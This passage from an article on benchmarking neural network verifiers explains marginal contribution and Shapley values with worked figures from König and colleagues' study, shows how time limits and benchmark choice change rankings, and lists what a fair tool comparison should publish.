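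Eight tools give 28 possible scatter plots, so König and colleagues also summarise the overlap in numbers. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only it solves among the tools compared, which is also the number that the virtual best solver would lose without it.

A strong tool can have a marginal contribution of zero. The table gives the results for the three GPU tools on the MNIST networks with ReLUs.

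| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 |

β-CROWN solved the most instances, but at least one of the other tools also solved each of them. Someone who already had both of those tools would gain nothing from adding it. Someone who could install only one would still do best with β-CROWN.

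The Shapley value, from game theory, takes both situations into account. A tool's Shapley value is the number of new instances it solves when it joins a collection built one tool at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. This is simpler to compute than it sounds, because only the first tool to join among those that solve an instance gets credit for it. Each of them is equally likely to be first, so an instance that m tools solve adds 1/m to the value of each.

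The published counts imply that all three GPU tools solved 948 of the MNIST instances. β-CROWN shared another 1,102 with MN-BaB alone and 197 with BaDNB alone. Its Shapley value is

948/3 + (1,102 + 197)/2 = 965.5,

which matches the 966 in the table. With only two tools, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their solved counts, so the measure is useful only for three or more.

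Marginal contribution depends heavily on which tools take part. Among the five CPU tools on MNIST, BaBSB solved the fewest instances, 358, but it was the only one to solve 23 of them. VeriNet solved 1,799, of which only 16 were solved by no other CPU tool. When König and colleagues added the GPU tools to the comparison, BaBSB's marginal contribution fell to zero. Entering a slightly modified copy of a tool can also reduce the original's marginal contribution to zero. In the ten-instance example, adding an exact copy of B would reduce B's marginal contribution at one hour from 4 to 0 and its Shapley value from 6.5 to 3.7, still above A's 2.7.

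Both measures also depend on the time limit. In the ten-instance example, raising the limit from 10 seconds to an hour changes A's marginal contribution from 2 to 1 and B's from 0 to 4. It changes A's Shapley value from 4 to 3.5 and B's from 2 to 6.5.

In their comparison of CPU and GPU tools, König and colleagues cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds because GPU machines cost 46.9 times as much to rent. On MNIST, β-CROWN lost only 2 of its 2,247 solved instances, BaDNB lost 17 and MN-BaB lost 20. The order of the three tools stayed the same on both sets of images, so an hour was much longer than necessary for ranking them by solved count. Marginal contributions are less stable because they are so small. MN-BaB lost 20 instances, which is more than the 18 that only MN-BaB had solved.

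The choice of benchmark can change the conclusions even more. König and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2022 competition found that α,β-CROWN was the only GPU tool with a positive marginal contribution in any of three groups of benchmarks. They think this differs from their own results most likely because the competition used a smaller set of 17 image classifiers. Competitors could also tune their tools for each benchmark, which may have contributed. Even so, on the convolutional and residual networks, the CPU tool Marabou solved 36 instances that no other tool solved, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN, although Marabou solved only 122 instances in total and α,β-CROWN solved 312. A user who looked only at the totals would probably have ignored Marabou.

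### What to publish

No single summary works for every reader. In October 2025, organisers and others involved in fifteen solver competitions met to discuss their methods. According to Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, the participants knew of no universal method for a fair comparison and favoured clear documentation and several measures, even if these lead to opposing rankings. For neural network verifiers, a comparison should include the following.

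1. **The limit and the reason for it.** Add the hardware, the memory limit, and whether the tools used default or tuned settings. In König and colleagues' study, nnenum often ran out of memory with 3 GB. With 30 GB it mostly timed out instead and solved few additional instances.
2. **The time and outcome of every run.** List proofs, counterexamples, "unknown", timeouts, memory failures, other errors and wrong answers separately, with the limit that applied to each run. Even for VNN-COMP 2026, this would take at most about 47,000 rows.
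3. **Solved counts at several limits.** Include at least one limit well below the full one, and count proofs and counterexamples separately.
4. **A plot of time per instance.** Label both axes, mark the limit with a line, and extend each curve to it. If instances had different limits, draw a separate plot for each group.
5. **Startup overhead.** Give each tool's overhead, and say whether the times include it and whether the limits allow for it.
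6. **Crossovers.** Give the range of limits over which each tool leads, and the size of the lead.
7. **Overlap.** For the leading tools, give the number of instances that both solve, that only one solves, and that neither solves. A scatter plot is worth adding when two tools are close.
8. **The definition of any average.** State which instances it covers and what time an unsolved run counts as. An average over solved instances should always appear beside the number solved.

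These details turn a vague claim into one that readers can check. "Tool B outperforms tool A" could become: "Of the ten instances, B solved nine within the one-hour limit and A solved six. A solved more at limits from 1 second to just under 20 seconds, the tools tied from 20 to just under 60 seconds, and B solved more from 60 seconds on. Both tools solved five of the instances, A alone solved one, and B alone solved four." If there is room for only one sentence, as in an abstract, it could be: "B solved nine of ten instances within an hour and A solved six, but A solved more at limits below 20 seconds."
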